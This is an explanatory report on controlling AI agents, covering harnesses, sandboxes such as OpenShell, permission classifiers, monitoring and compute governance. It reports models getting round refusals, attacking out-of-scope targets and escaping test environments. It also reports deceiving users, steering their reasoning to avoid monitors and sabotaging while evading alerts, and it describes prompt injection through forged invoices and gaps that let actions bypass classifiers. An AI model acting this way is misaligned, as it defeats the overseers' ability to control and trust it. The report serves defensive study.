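# Who Controls AI Agents: Agent Control Software, Divided Responsibility and Compute Governance

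## Who can control an AI agent, and at which layer

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to work towards a goal. It can open files, send email, run code or move money, while a chatbot only returns text. The result of each step goes back to the model before it chooses the next. As companies gave agents access to their data and accounts in 2025 and 2026, a market grew for software, and some hardware, that controls what agents may do. When Microsoft introduced its agent control software, it cited a forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028 from a Microsoft-sponsored paper by the research firm IDC.

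An AI agent can act only when several programs and machines, often from different companies, work together. Control over the agent is therefore divided, and somebody could stop it at any of these components.

Definitions of "agent" differ. Lynch and Harang (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk for the Black Hat security conference, call an application an agent if it feeds the model's output back in as input for further requests, or if the model uses authority that a person has delegated to it and acts as that person. A fixed chain of three model calls would meet the first condition, even though its designer knows the whole flow of data in advance. The agents that are hard to control meet both conditions and also decide for themselves which steps to take.

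A company might let an agent handle its supplier invoices. The agent reads the invoices as they arrive by email and checks each one in the accounts system. It pays those under 5,000 euros and leaves the rest to a clerk.

### From a goal to a payment

The clerk's instruction ("process today's invoices") goes first to the harness, the program around the model that runs the loop, calls the tools and holds the context. The harness then sends the model the context, which is the text the model works from: the instruction, a list of the available tools, and the results of any earlier steps.

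The model can only return text, so it has no direct access to a mailbox or bank account. To use a tool, it writes a structured request, for instance to fetch the unread messages in the invoices folder. The harness recognises the request and calls the matching tool, which is ordinary code. The harness and its tools run in an environment called the runtime, which can isolate them and block their requests. If the runtime allows the connection, the mail server returns the messages, and the harness adds them to the context and calls the model again.

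Some turns later, the model proposes a payment of 3,200 euros to a supplier's account. The harness calls the payment tool, the runtime opens a connection to the bank, and the bank checks the credentials sent with the order and transfers the money. After that, the company can no longer undo the payment by discarding the agent's work and starting again, and has to ask for its money back.

The invoice came from outside, which complicates every step after the first. An email with the line "our bank details have changed, please pay this one today" enters the same context as the clerk's instruction, and the model may act on either. Lynch and Harang warn that attackers may be able to control the model that drives an agent, and advise great care over which tools the agent can access.

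### Five layers and three parties

Three kinds of organisation share control over that payment. The developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the model and often supplies the harness too. An infrastructure vendor supplies the chips, cloud, runtime or management software on which agents run. The enterprise, here the company with the invoices, uses agents on its own tasks, data and accounts.

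| Layer | What it does | How it could stop a bad payment | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets the goal and proposes each action | Decline to propose a payment that looks fraudulent | Developer |
| Harness | Runs the loop, holds the context, calls the tools | Wait for the clerk's approval, or offer no payment tool | Often the developer (Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI); otherwise an open-source project or the enterprise |
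| Runtime | Executes the harness and tools, isolates them, refuses requests | Block connections to any system outside an approved list | Infrastructure vendor supplies it, enterprise sets the rules |
| Identity and management | Gives the agent an account, records it, grants and withdraws its access | Issue an account with no right to pay over 5,000 euros, or suspend it | Enterprise, on a vendor's software |
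| Hardware | Runs the model and carries the agent's traffic | Cut the agent's connection from a separate processor | Infrastructure vendor, including cloud companies |

In the runtime and management rows, supplying the mechanism and writing the rules are separate jobs. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes a runtime that denies access by default and can let an agent read through an interface while blocking it from writing through the same one. But someone at the enterprise has to specify which interfaces the agent needs. If that person lets the agent write to the payments interface and sets no further conditions, the agent can send money to a fraudster while the software works as sold. Much of the argument over responsibility concerns cases like this, where the mechanism works but the rules allow harm.

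The management layer, known as the control plane, is the central console and services through which an organisation registers, authorises, monitors and stops its agents. Microsoft lists five functions for its version, Agent 365: a registry of agents, access control, a map of the connections among agents, people and data, links to the company's applications, and security. The control plane records that the invoice agent exists and what it may access, but the runtime, where the agent's code executes, is what refuses an individual request.

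Both depend on whose account the agent uses. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes agents that work with an employee's delegated access from agents with their own credentials. The invoice agent could be either kind, and the bank's log would show the clerk's name or the agent's accordingly.

Vendors have not agreed on how to divide these layers. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, from August 2026, has one row for software that coordinates several harnesses and another for the systems that serve the model, and it places identity inside the runtime. Five weeks later, NVIDIA divided the field into application, runtime and infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*. The August post adds that its layers are functional roles, so one product may combine several, and a deployment may split one role across several services.

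Some companies supply several layers. Microsoft sells the control plane, the identity system beneath it (Entra), tools for building agents (Copilot Studio and Foundry) and, in a preview limited to the United States in May 2026, cloud PCs on which agents run. NVIDIA covers more of the hardware. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) describes a design in which Vera Rubin systems run the models, Vera processors run the harnesses together with OpenShell, and BlueField-4 chips run the monitoring software, Sentry. BlueField-4 is a data processing unit (DPU), a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic and can inspect it independently of the server.

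Conversely, a single agent can have a different supplier at every layer. According to VentureBeat's account of NVIDIA's 2026 developer conference, Palo Alto Networks enforces rules on the BlueField processor, Cisco runs a separate filter at the prompt, and JFrog checks the software packages that go into the system.

NVIDIA (2026) argues that agent safety needs "independent security controls". The controls in its design are independent of the agent, but an enterprise that buys the whole design still depends on one vendor for both the machine that runs the agent and the machine that monitors it. NVIDIA's argument does not cover this separate risk.

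### Behavioural and infrastructure controls

NVIDIA's August post also divided controls into two kinds, a distinction that has become useful for sorting products. Behavioural controls, which include the model's training, the instructions in its prompt and the logic of the harness, influence what an agent tries to do. Infrastructure controls limit what the agent can do, whatever it tries. They sit in the environment around the agent: its identity, permissions, process isolation and the record of its actions.

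A 5,000-euro spending limit written into the prompt is a behavioural control. The model will probably stay within it, but a cleverly worded invoice may get the model to exceed it. If the bank enforces the same limit on the agent's account, a payment order for 5,200 euros fails regardless of why the model proposed it.

NVIDIA argues for control at the lower layers because a control in the harness still depends on how the model will behave. Harnesses are also becoming easier to alter. In DeepSeek Harness, for example, core behaviours are plugins that users can replace, and a layer designed to be modified is poorly suited to preventing its own modification. Safety logic in the harness also encodes assumptions about models that become outdated as models improve. NVIDIA therefore holds that the runtime and its policy must be in place before the agent starts, with the harness inside them, because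 a check that the agent can skip does not protect anybody. The post concludes that both kinds of control are necessary, but "only one is authoritative".

NVIDIA, the company that reaches this conclusion, sells the authoritative kind of control. OpenShell is open source, but NVIDIA promotes it together with its own processors, and Sentry requires supported hardware. The reasoning doesn't depend on trusting NVIDIA, since least privilege (giving a program only the access its task needs) and isolation were standard practice in computer security long before anyone built agents. Still, the distinction makes the lower layers look better than they are in a couple of ways.

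A harness can contain hard limits. If its code offers no payment tool, or waits for the clerk to approve each payment, the limit holds however the model behaves, provided that the agent cannot rewrite the harness or reach the bank by another route. Whether the agent can get around a control therefore matters more than the layer at which the control sits. NVIDIA makes a similar point when it defines the security boundary by the paths to an effect that the agent cannot bypass.

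The other weakness is that an action can be permitted and still be wrong. Suppose a forged invoice for 4,900 euros arrives with the fraudster's account number in place of the supplier's. The payment order goes to an approved bank, through an approved tool, for an amount under the limit, so it passes all three checks. A rule that compares the account number with the one on file would catch the fraud, but only if someone had written that rule. Otherwise the company depends on the model to detect the fraud. A limit on each payment also doesn't prevent ten payments of 4,900 euros, which would require a second limit on the total. NVIDIA concedes that policy can be wrong and that an interface the policy allows can have effects outside the intended controls.

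The same post sorts agent work into four profiles, ranging from isolated coding on disposable data to deliberate attack tests with unguarded models. The invoice agent belongs in the third profile, production, where NVIDIA asks for access limited to what the task requires, independent checks, and human approval of high-impact actions. Whether 4,900 euros is high-impact depends on the company's cash flow and history of fraud, so a vendor can't decide this for the company.

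### A market less than a year old

Microsoft announced Agent 365 in November 2025, at first for customers in its early-access programme, and made it generally available on 1 May 2026 at 15 dollars per user per month. NVIDIA announced its runtime, OpenShell, on 16 March 2026 as the centrepiece of a wider toolkit for building agents (AI News, 2026). Digital Watch's *NVIDIA introduces infrastructure-level security model for autonomous AI agents* described OpenShell as still in early preview.

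Over the summer, several developers reported that agents under test had broken out of their evaluation environments and reached systems they were not supposed to access. NVIDIA cited these incidents as a reason for its Open Agent Safety Platform, which it launched on 28 September and which combines OpenShell with the Sentry monitor. NVIDIA said in its press release that in every incident the agents had circumvented controls at the application layer. That interpretation is the one that most favours NVIDIA, because it sells controls below that layer. On 21 October the company followed with the OpenShell Reference Architecture, the full-stack design with Vera Rubin, Vera and BlueField-4.

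Such announcements contain little information about actual use. IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the developers whose agents enterprises can run on the October design. It also lists about a dozen security and software companies that are integrating with it. The two banks it names, BBVA and Santander, are working with NVIDIA to "explore" it. NVIDIA claims that Sentry stops a straying agent within milliseconds, and both IT-Online and Help Net Security repeat the claim without testing it.

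### The other approach: governing compute

Compute governance, an older approach to controlling AI, regulates the computing hardware AI needs rather than individual agents, by observing, allocating or restricting that hardware. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide, and few companies make those chips or own them in such quantities. A government can therefore control their export, ask cloud companies who is renting them, or place duties on any developer whose training run exceeds a set size. Regulators measure a run's size by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, it uses. Running a trained model, known as inference, also requires chips, and agents use a lot of inference because every turn of the loop sends a new request to the model.

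Agent controls govern individual actions, such as making a payment or opening a file. Compute governance applies earlier and more coarsely, to who can build or run a system of a given power and at what scale. Agent controls might make compute governance unnecessary, since even a very capable model does limited harm inside a boundary that holds. The reverse is equally arguable, because a boundary holds only where an enterprise has bought one and configured it well, while a limit on chips applies to careful and careless users alike. The two may also complement each other, or both may miss some dangerous uses of AI that appear in neither an enterprise's console nor a regulator's count of chips. NVIDIA has a stake in both because it makes the chips that compute governance tries to count and now sells the processors used to monitor agents.

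## Limits built into the model and the harness by developers

The company that trains a model shapes its behaviour before any agent runs on it. Unless the company publishes the weights (the trained parameters that make up the model), it usually also runs the model for its customers, or has a cloud partner do so. This gives it controls that no enterprise can build. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it wrote that its safeguards had to cover both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

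| Control | What goes in | What decides | What comes out | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope training | The task and the rest of the context | The model's trained habits | An action, a question or a refusal | Developer |
| Ranked instructions | Text from several authors | The model, trained on the ranking | Obedience to one instruction over another | Developer sets the ranking; enterprise writes some of the instructions |
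| Permission mode | A proposed action | The user, fixed rules or a classifier | Approval, a block or a question | Developer builds the modes; enterprise or user picks one |
| Monitoring | Records of whole agent runs | A second model, then staff | An alert, sometimes a stopped run | Developer |
| Tiered access | Test results, signals about the customer | The developer's policy and staff | The full model, a more cautious one or none | Developer |
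| Suspension | An alert or an incident | The developer's staff | No further answers from the model | Developer |

### Training an agent to stay within its task

An agent's scope is what its user has authorised, explicitly or by implication. A clerk who asks an agent to process the day's invoices has authorised it to read the mailbox, but not to use an administrator's password it finds there.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains its models on many worked examples of its Model Spec, the rules it sets for model behaviour. It also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training on other tasks. The effects of this training are built into the model's weights, which the enterprise uses as supplied.

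OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without their usual safeguards. In one test, each run began just after the environment had refused the agent access to something. Sol looked for a way around the refusal in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the assignment. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

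OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each write the final turn. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one of the Astra cases, the user had asked it to find out why notifications arrived twice, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. The gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed these signs.

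The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Astra before release in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises and published the result on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The newer model therefore did worse than the older ones, the reverse of OpenAI's own findings. The classifiers that normally block such activity were off, and no real system was within reach. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it.

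Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks on out-of-scope targets. OpenAI reports, also from AISI's testing, that Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is well below the 29.2% figure, so the two sets of results should not be pooled.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its result, because Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be fake and might behave better where it believed they were real. That is only partly reassuring, since in earlier incidents models from other developers wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. The problem also extends beyond Astra. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported in July that every model AISI had put through its cyber evaluations tried to cheat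 at least some of the time.

### Ranking instructions by their author

Developers train a model to rank instructions by who gave them, which helps it tell the clerk's request from a sentence in an invoice. In OpenAI's scheme, system instructions and the application builder's instructions outrank the user's, and third-party text, such as an email or a web page, should not redirect the agent. An enterprise that builds its own invoice agent writes the builder's instructions, so it can place "never change a supplier's bank details" above anything the clerk types, though it can't change the ranking itself.

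OpenAI also supplies a confirmation policy, written instructions that tell the agent when to stop and ask, such as before a purchase. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplace applications with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases without the policy and 7.4% with it. Astra made them in 6.8% without it and 4.3% with it. The policy therefore reduced the rate for Sol, the older model, about as much as a generation of training did. The tests were designed to cause trouble and don't measure the ordinary error rate, but 4.3% is high for an agent that pays invoices.

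OpenAI reports that Astra resists 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in third-party content, up from 96.23%. That figure is an average over single queries, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, a 0.21% chance of success per attempt would grow to about 3% over fifteen attempts. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, ran a harder set of 1,810 attacks. It estimated that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed in 8.5% of cases for Astra, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

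### From asking every time to automatic approval

The harness can also hold an action back until somebody approves it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue": users accepted 93% of the prompts and over time stopped paying close attention to them. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. The same users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read some requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

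In Anthropic's auto mode, software makes most of the decisions about whether an agent may take an action. The agent can proceed unchecked when it uses a read-only tool, takes an action covered by a narrow rule the user has written, or edits files inside the project folder, where version control can reverse the changes. A second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks every other action, including shell commands and web requests. The classifier first makes a quick check that errs towards blocking, and only the actions flagged by that check get a slower review with reasoning. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness asks the user to step in, or ends the process if no user is present.

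The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that it can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes tool results so that a hostile web page never reaches the classifier. As a result, the classifier can't determine where the agent got a detail that the user never mentioned, a limitation Anthropic accepts. If the invoice agent had a check of this design, the check would receive the order to pay a certain account but not the invoice, so it couldn't determine whether the account number came from the supplier's file or a forged email.

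Anthropic writes the part of the classifier's instructions that governs how to interpret actions and consent. Customers can edit three other parts: which systems count as trusted, what to block and which exceptions to allow. Administrators can set a default mode for the whole organisation or disable auto mode. Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans have started in auto mode by default. Enterprise customers had to opt in at that point, and in October Anthropic promised to email their administrators before changing the default for them too. Such a default gives the developer real power because many customers will never change it.

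Codex has a similar arrangement, Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands that would run outside a preset sandbox. When OpenAI examined what agents do after a denial, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort tried to get round the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, and exploited gaps in a badly configured set-up in 0.3% of runs. Astra made no such attempt.

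In Anthropic's first published tests of auto mode, which approves agents' actions automatically, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents its staff used. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, a sample too small for a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who had asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

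For the August announcement, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and swap one permission prompt in each session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused only about 5%. But the testers worked in a made-up environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and a developer with a live database to protect might check commands more carefully.

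Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. Anthropic presents this as evidence for auto mode, but without either safeguard, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the latest Claude models, compared with 19.03% against Sol. Nearly all of Claude's resistance therefore came from the model, which left few attacks for auto mode's classifier to stop. Auto-review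 stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded against Sol. OpenAI has since changed Auto-review, so its figure may be out of date.

Tests that look for the classifier's weak points give higher error rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, built synthetic attacks that got past auto mode 12% of the time, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in a stress test on 128 deliberately ambiguous system-administration scenarios. Many of these actions never reached the classifier because the agent made the same change by editing a file in the project folder. The article quotes the older 93% approval figure, so the test presumably used an early version, and ambiguous cases are the hardest kind. But the file-editing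 route is a design flaw that a more accurate classifier would not fix. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Monitoring, restricted access and suspension

A permission check covers one agent's session, but a developer that hosts its model can look at all its customers' sessions. With Astra's launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced monitoring of every outside customer request in which the model uses tools. A second model reads the whole run: inputs, tool calls, results and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. For the most serious alerts, the version OpenAI uses internally pages staff who can stop the work.

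Suppose a fraudster sends the same forged invoice to forty companies. Each company sees one payment to a new account, but a developer whose model runs all forty companies' agents could see forty payments to the same account if it keeps the records and its customers let it combine them. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, for example, used data only from accounts that had agreed to this.

Monitoring also depends on what the model reveals. Astra writes shorter chains of thought than Sol and is better at controlling them. When OpenAI told the models to follow an arbitrary constraint on their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length chains and Sol in 16.1%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a task and hide it, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the alert that pages the security team. A more sensitive monitor that could read the entire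 run missed almost nothing, but OpenAI had built it for that one test with little concern for false alarms.

An agent can keep running for hours even when monitoring raises an alarm quickly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an OpenAI agent that got onto the internet during training on 20 September. Monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, which would be long enough for an invoice agent to make all its payments.

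The developer can also decide who gets a capability. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In August, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that level, it paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also trained the model so that it can refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk, which means two customers may get different answers to the same request.

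In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that Astra and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. AISI cautioned that the network had no human defenders and was unlike most real ones.

OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 28 September that it would not release the model because internal tests had found it below the company's safety and alignment standards. The model deceived users more than its predecessor did and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it gave up less often on hard tasks, but it also continued without permission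 and turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it remains hard to balance persistence with staying within the permitted scope.

No enterprise could have used this control, because none had the model. OpenAI alone made the choice, using a standard it had set for itself.

After release, the developer can still stop serving the model. Fortune reported that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer could also refuse requests from a customer's account. The agent could then plan no further steps, although a script it had already scheduled would still run. The enterprise can't reverse this decision, and its legitimate invoices would be delayed too.

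### How much these limits are worth

NVIDIA's own security testers found evidence for its objection that such limits depend on the model's behaviour and on a harness users can alter. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on their six months of attacks on various agents, in which prompt-based defences, including second models acting as judges, were "routinely subverted". The measurements from OpenAI and Anthropic also support the objection. Every classifier and trained habit described above failed some of the time when somebody tried hard enough, and many users had switched off Claude Code's questions themselves.

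The objection applies less to some developer controls than to others. An agent can't use persuasion to get around a suspended account or a decision not to release its model. These controls are as firm as a blocked network connection, but they depend on people, who may act too late or in the developer's commercial interests.

The best argument for the softer controls is that they take account of what the user wanted. Anthropic describes an agent that was told to "cancel my job", searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The account may well have had the right to delete that job, in which case a permission rule would have allowed the command. Only a check that compares the command with the request could detect that the job might belong to somebody else. However, Anthropic's classifier made most of its mistakes on this kind of comparison.

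The enterprise can also look for signs of intent, since it has the clerk's messages and the agent's actions and could run its own classifier. It may not have the model's raw reasoning. Even Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra for OpenAI, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought for comparison. But the developer's advantage from seeing that reasoning is shrinking as the reasoning reveals less. Its more lasting advantage is that it can see activity across customers, which no sandbox or spending limit inside one company can replace. For individual dangerous actions, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended from the start using auto mode in isolated environments, which amounts to advice not to rely on the classifier alone.

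### When the weights are open

Most of these controls disappear if the developer publishes the weights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for delaying an open model in 2025, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). The published model keeps its scope training and its ranking of instructions, but anyone with the skill and hardware can retrain it to weaken them. The user picks the harness and its permission modes. If the model runs on the user's own machines, the developer sees no traffic and has no account to suspend. A company that hosts an open model for others can monitor its customers and cut them off, but they can then move elsewhere.

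That freedom has legitimate uses. Axios reported that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack, the guardrails of US frontier models hindered its work, so it switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Attackers can make the same switch. Once a developer publishes an open model, it can't enforce any later decision about that model. If a fault like GPT-6.1 Astra's came to light a week after release, the developer could publish a better version but not withdraw the first.

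## Sandboxes, policy engines and hardware monitors outside the agent

An enterprise that runs an open-weight model loses most of the developer's protections, but the agent still has to go through the enterprise's machines and software to open a file or reach the bank. A check at that point works the same way whether the model is well trained, badly trained or acting on a forged invoice. The agent cannot bypass the check unless it has another route to the file or the bank.

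Vendors put controls on agents in different places. OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime, confines the whole environment an agent works in. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy, a service in Amazon's cloud, checks an agent's calls to its tools. Sentry, also from NVIDIA, monitors the agent from a separate processor.

### How OpenShell confines an agent

OpenShell runs each agent in its own sandbox. The kernel, the core of the operating system, limits what programs in the sandbox can do. According to NVIDIA, these limits also cover code that the agent writes and programs that it starts. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to delete a file could write a script to delete it.

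Each sandbox has a supervisor, a program that checks outgoing requests against the policy. A gateway manages many sandboxes and delivers their policies. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, which calls the gateway the control plane, the supervisor runs inside the sandbox and starts the agent as a restricted process.

NVIDIA's later *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a greater separation between the agent and its supervisor. The sandbox passes each connection request to the supervisor over a private channel. When the agent runs in Docker, a common system for isolating programs, its container has no network connection of its own, so the agent can't gain network access by ignoring the settings that direct its traffic to the supervisor.

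The policy is a text file that people can read, review and keep under version control. It covers four areas.

| Area | Default | Can an operator change it while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | System folders are read-only; the working folder and a temporary folder are writable; all other paths are out of reach | No |
| Processes | The agent runs as an ordinary user without administrator rights, and the kernel blocks dangerous operations | No |
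| Network | The supervisor refuses every outgoing connection | Yes |
| Credentials | The agent has access to no service until an operator attaches one | Yes |

OpenShell locks the file and process rules when it creates the sandbox. To change them, an operator has to destroy the sandbox and build another. The network rules need to be more flexible, because people can rarely predict every address a long task will need.

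A network rule names a destination and the programs that may contact it. OpenShell takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each permitted program when it first observes the program, and refuses the connection if the file later changes. This prevents the agent from replacing an approved program with its own under the same name, but OpenShell accepts the first version without verifying it.

The supervisor can also check what a web request would do by reading its method, such as GET to fetch data or PUT to replace it, and its path, which identifies the item. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, the default rules in an early version of OpenShell allowed the program git to download code from GitHub but not upload any. A company could use the same kind of rule to let its invoice agent read supplier records but not change them.

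The supervisor also keeps passwords and access keys away from the agent, which receives only a placeholder. When the agent sends a request, the supervisor checks the destination and then replaces the placeholder with the real credential. NVIDIA's security testers spent six months attacking agents. Where a company restricted outgoing connections, the testers had to work entirely through the agent, which slowed them down. They still got credentials out of some agents through the chat window, because the credentials were stored where the agent could read them. Placeholders prevent this kind of leak, but an agent can still misuse the access a credential gives in any request the policy allows.

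### Rules that log without blocking

OpenShell denies by default, but that default applies to destinations. Once a policy permits a destination, the standard settings are much looser.

If a rule for the accounts system omits the field that names the type of traffic, the supervisor checks the destination and the calling program but allows any method and any path. If the rule includes that field and restricts methods and paths, OpenShell by default logs requests that break the restrictions but still forwards them. It blocks them only if someone changes a setting from "audit" to "enforce". Under the default setting, a company could therefore write a read-only rule for its supplier records and the agent could still change them, because OpenShell would only log the violations.

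NVIDIA recommends that operators begin in audit mode, because a mistaken rule would otherwise stop legitimate work. That is reasonable, but it relies on someone remembering to turn on blocking later. Even a sample policy from NVIDIA that blocks violations gives curl, a general tool for web requests, "full" access to one address, which permits every request method there. The best-practices guide lists this setting as a common mistake when finer rules would do.

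The file rules have a similar gap. If the host machine can't apply some of the file restrictions in a policy, OpenShell by default skips them, raises a high-severity warning and starts the agent. A basic set of restrictions always applies, and operators can choose a stricter setting that stops the agent from starting in this case. Because the protection depends on these choices, a customer can learn little from a supplier's statement that its agents run in OpenShell unless the customer also sees the policy file.

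### When an agent asks for more access

OpenShell blocks a request to an unlisted destination and shows it to an operator, who can approve it. An approved destination stays open for as long as that sandbox exists, including after a restart.

Another feature, off by default, lets the agent draft the change itself. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* explains that when OpenShell refuses a request, it tells the agent which rule was missing. The agent reads its current policy and proposes a new rule, preferably for one method and the narrowest path that works. The gateway stores the proposal until a developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects it. If the developer approves it, OpenShell loads the rule into the running sandbox and the agent tries again. If the developer rejects it, the agent receives the reason and can propose a narrower rule. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform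 to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* adds that Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack so that people can decide on such requests in a chat message.

The agent also submits a rationale, which is the weak point of the procedure. If a forged invoice has misled the agent, the rationale may be wrong or come from the attacker. NVIDIA tells reviewers to judge the rule itself and treat the rationale as "supporting context".

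An OpenShell reviewer approves a standing rule, whereas the permission prompts in Claude Code, nearly all of which users accepted, often covered a single command. OpenShell reviewers should therefore get fewer questions, but a careless answer does more damage.

An AI model can also take the reviewer's place. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes an experiment in which NVIDIA had agents try to obtain write access to a protected code repository. The agents had ten half-hour sessions and two lasting two hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and got one wrong, approving a malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

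The result supports having a second check behind the reviewer, but the evidence is weak. NVIDIA ran the test on its own product, against one target, for nine hours in total. The one bad proposal was malformed, so the test does not show whether OpenShell would have rejected a well-formed rule with the same effect.

### Checking a policy before anyone relies on it

A long policy can permit something that none of its writers intended, especially when a connection to an outside service brings its own permissions. Developers usually check for this by trying sample requests and seeing which ones get through. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) points out that such tests cover only a few of the endless possible requests. The problem gets worse when an AI agent drafts the policy, because the agent may produce rules that pass the existing tests but fail on anything else.

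A logic-based check covers all the requests at once. An operator first writes a boundary that the policy must respect, such as "the invoice agent never changes a supplier's record". The software then searches for an action that the policy permits but that falls outside the boundary. If it can prove that no such action exists, the policy respects the boundary in every case that the model of the system covers. Otherwise it produces an example, such as a PUT request to a supplier's record that an overly broad rule permits.

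NVIDIA's OpenShell includes a prover of this kind, which accounts for permissions that service connections add. In August 2026, Google released a similar tool for rules written in its Common Expression Language. The tool is built on Z3, a widely used theorem prover.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* describes the prover as verifying the safety of an agent's actions. NVIDIA describes it more narrowly, as establishing what a policy permits. A policy that lets the agent change bank details will pass if nobody included those details in the boundary. The proof also covers only the permissions that the software models, which may not include the rights a company's account has at the bank.

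### Amazon's check between the agent and its tools

Amazon introduced AgentCore Policy as a preview in December 2025. It works with AgentCore Gateway, a service that lets agents use a company's programs and outside services as tools. According to Amazon's documentation, a policy engine attached to the gateway intercepts each tool call, checks it against the company's rules, and allows or refuses it.

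Companies write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon developed for authorisation. A Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. It states who may act (the principal), what they may do (the action) and on what (the resource), and it can add conditions. The engine combines the rules in a simple way:

- If no rule permits a request, the engine refuses it.
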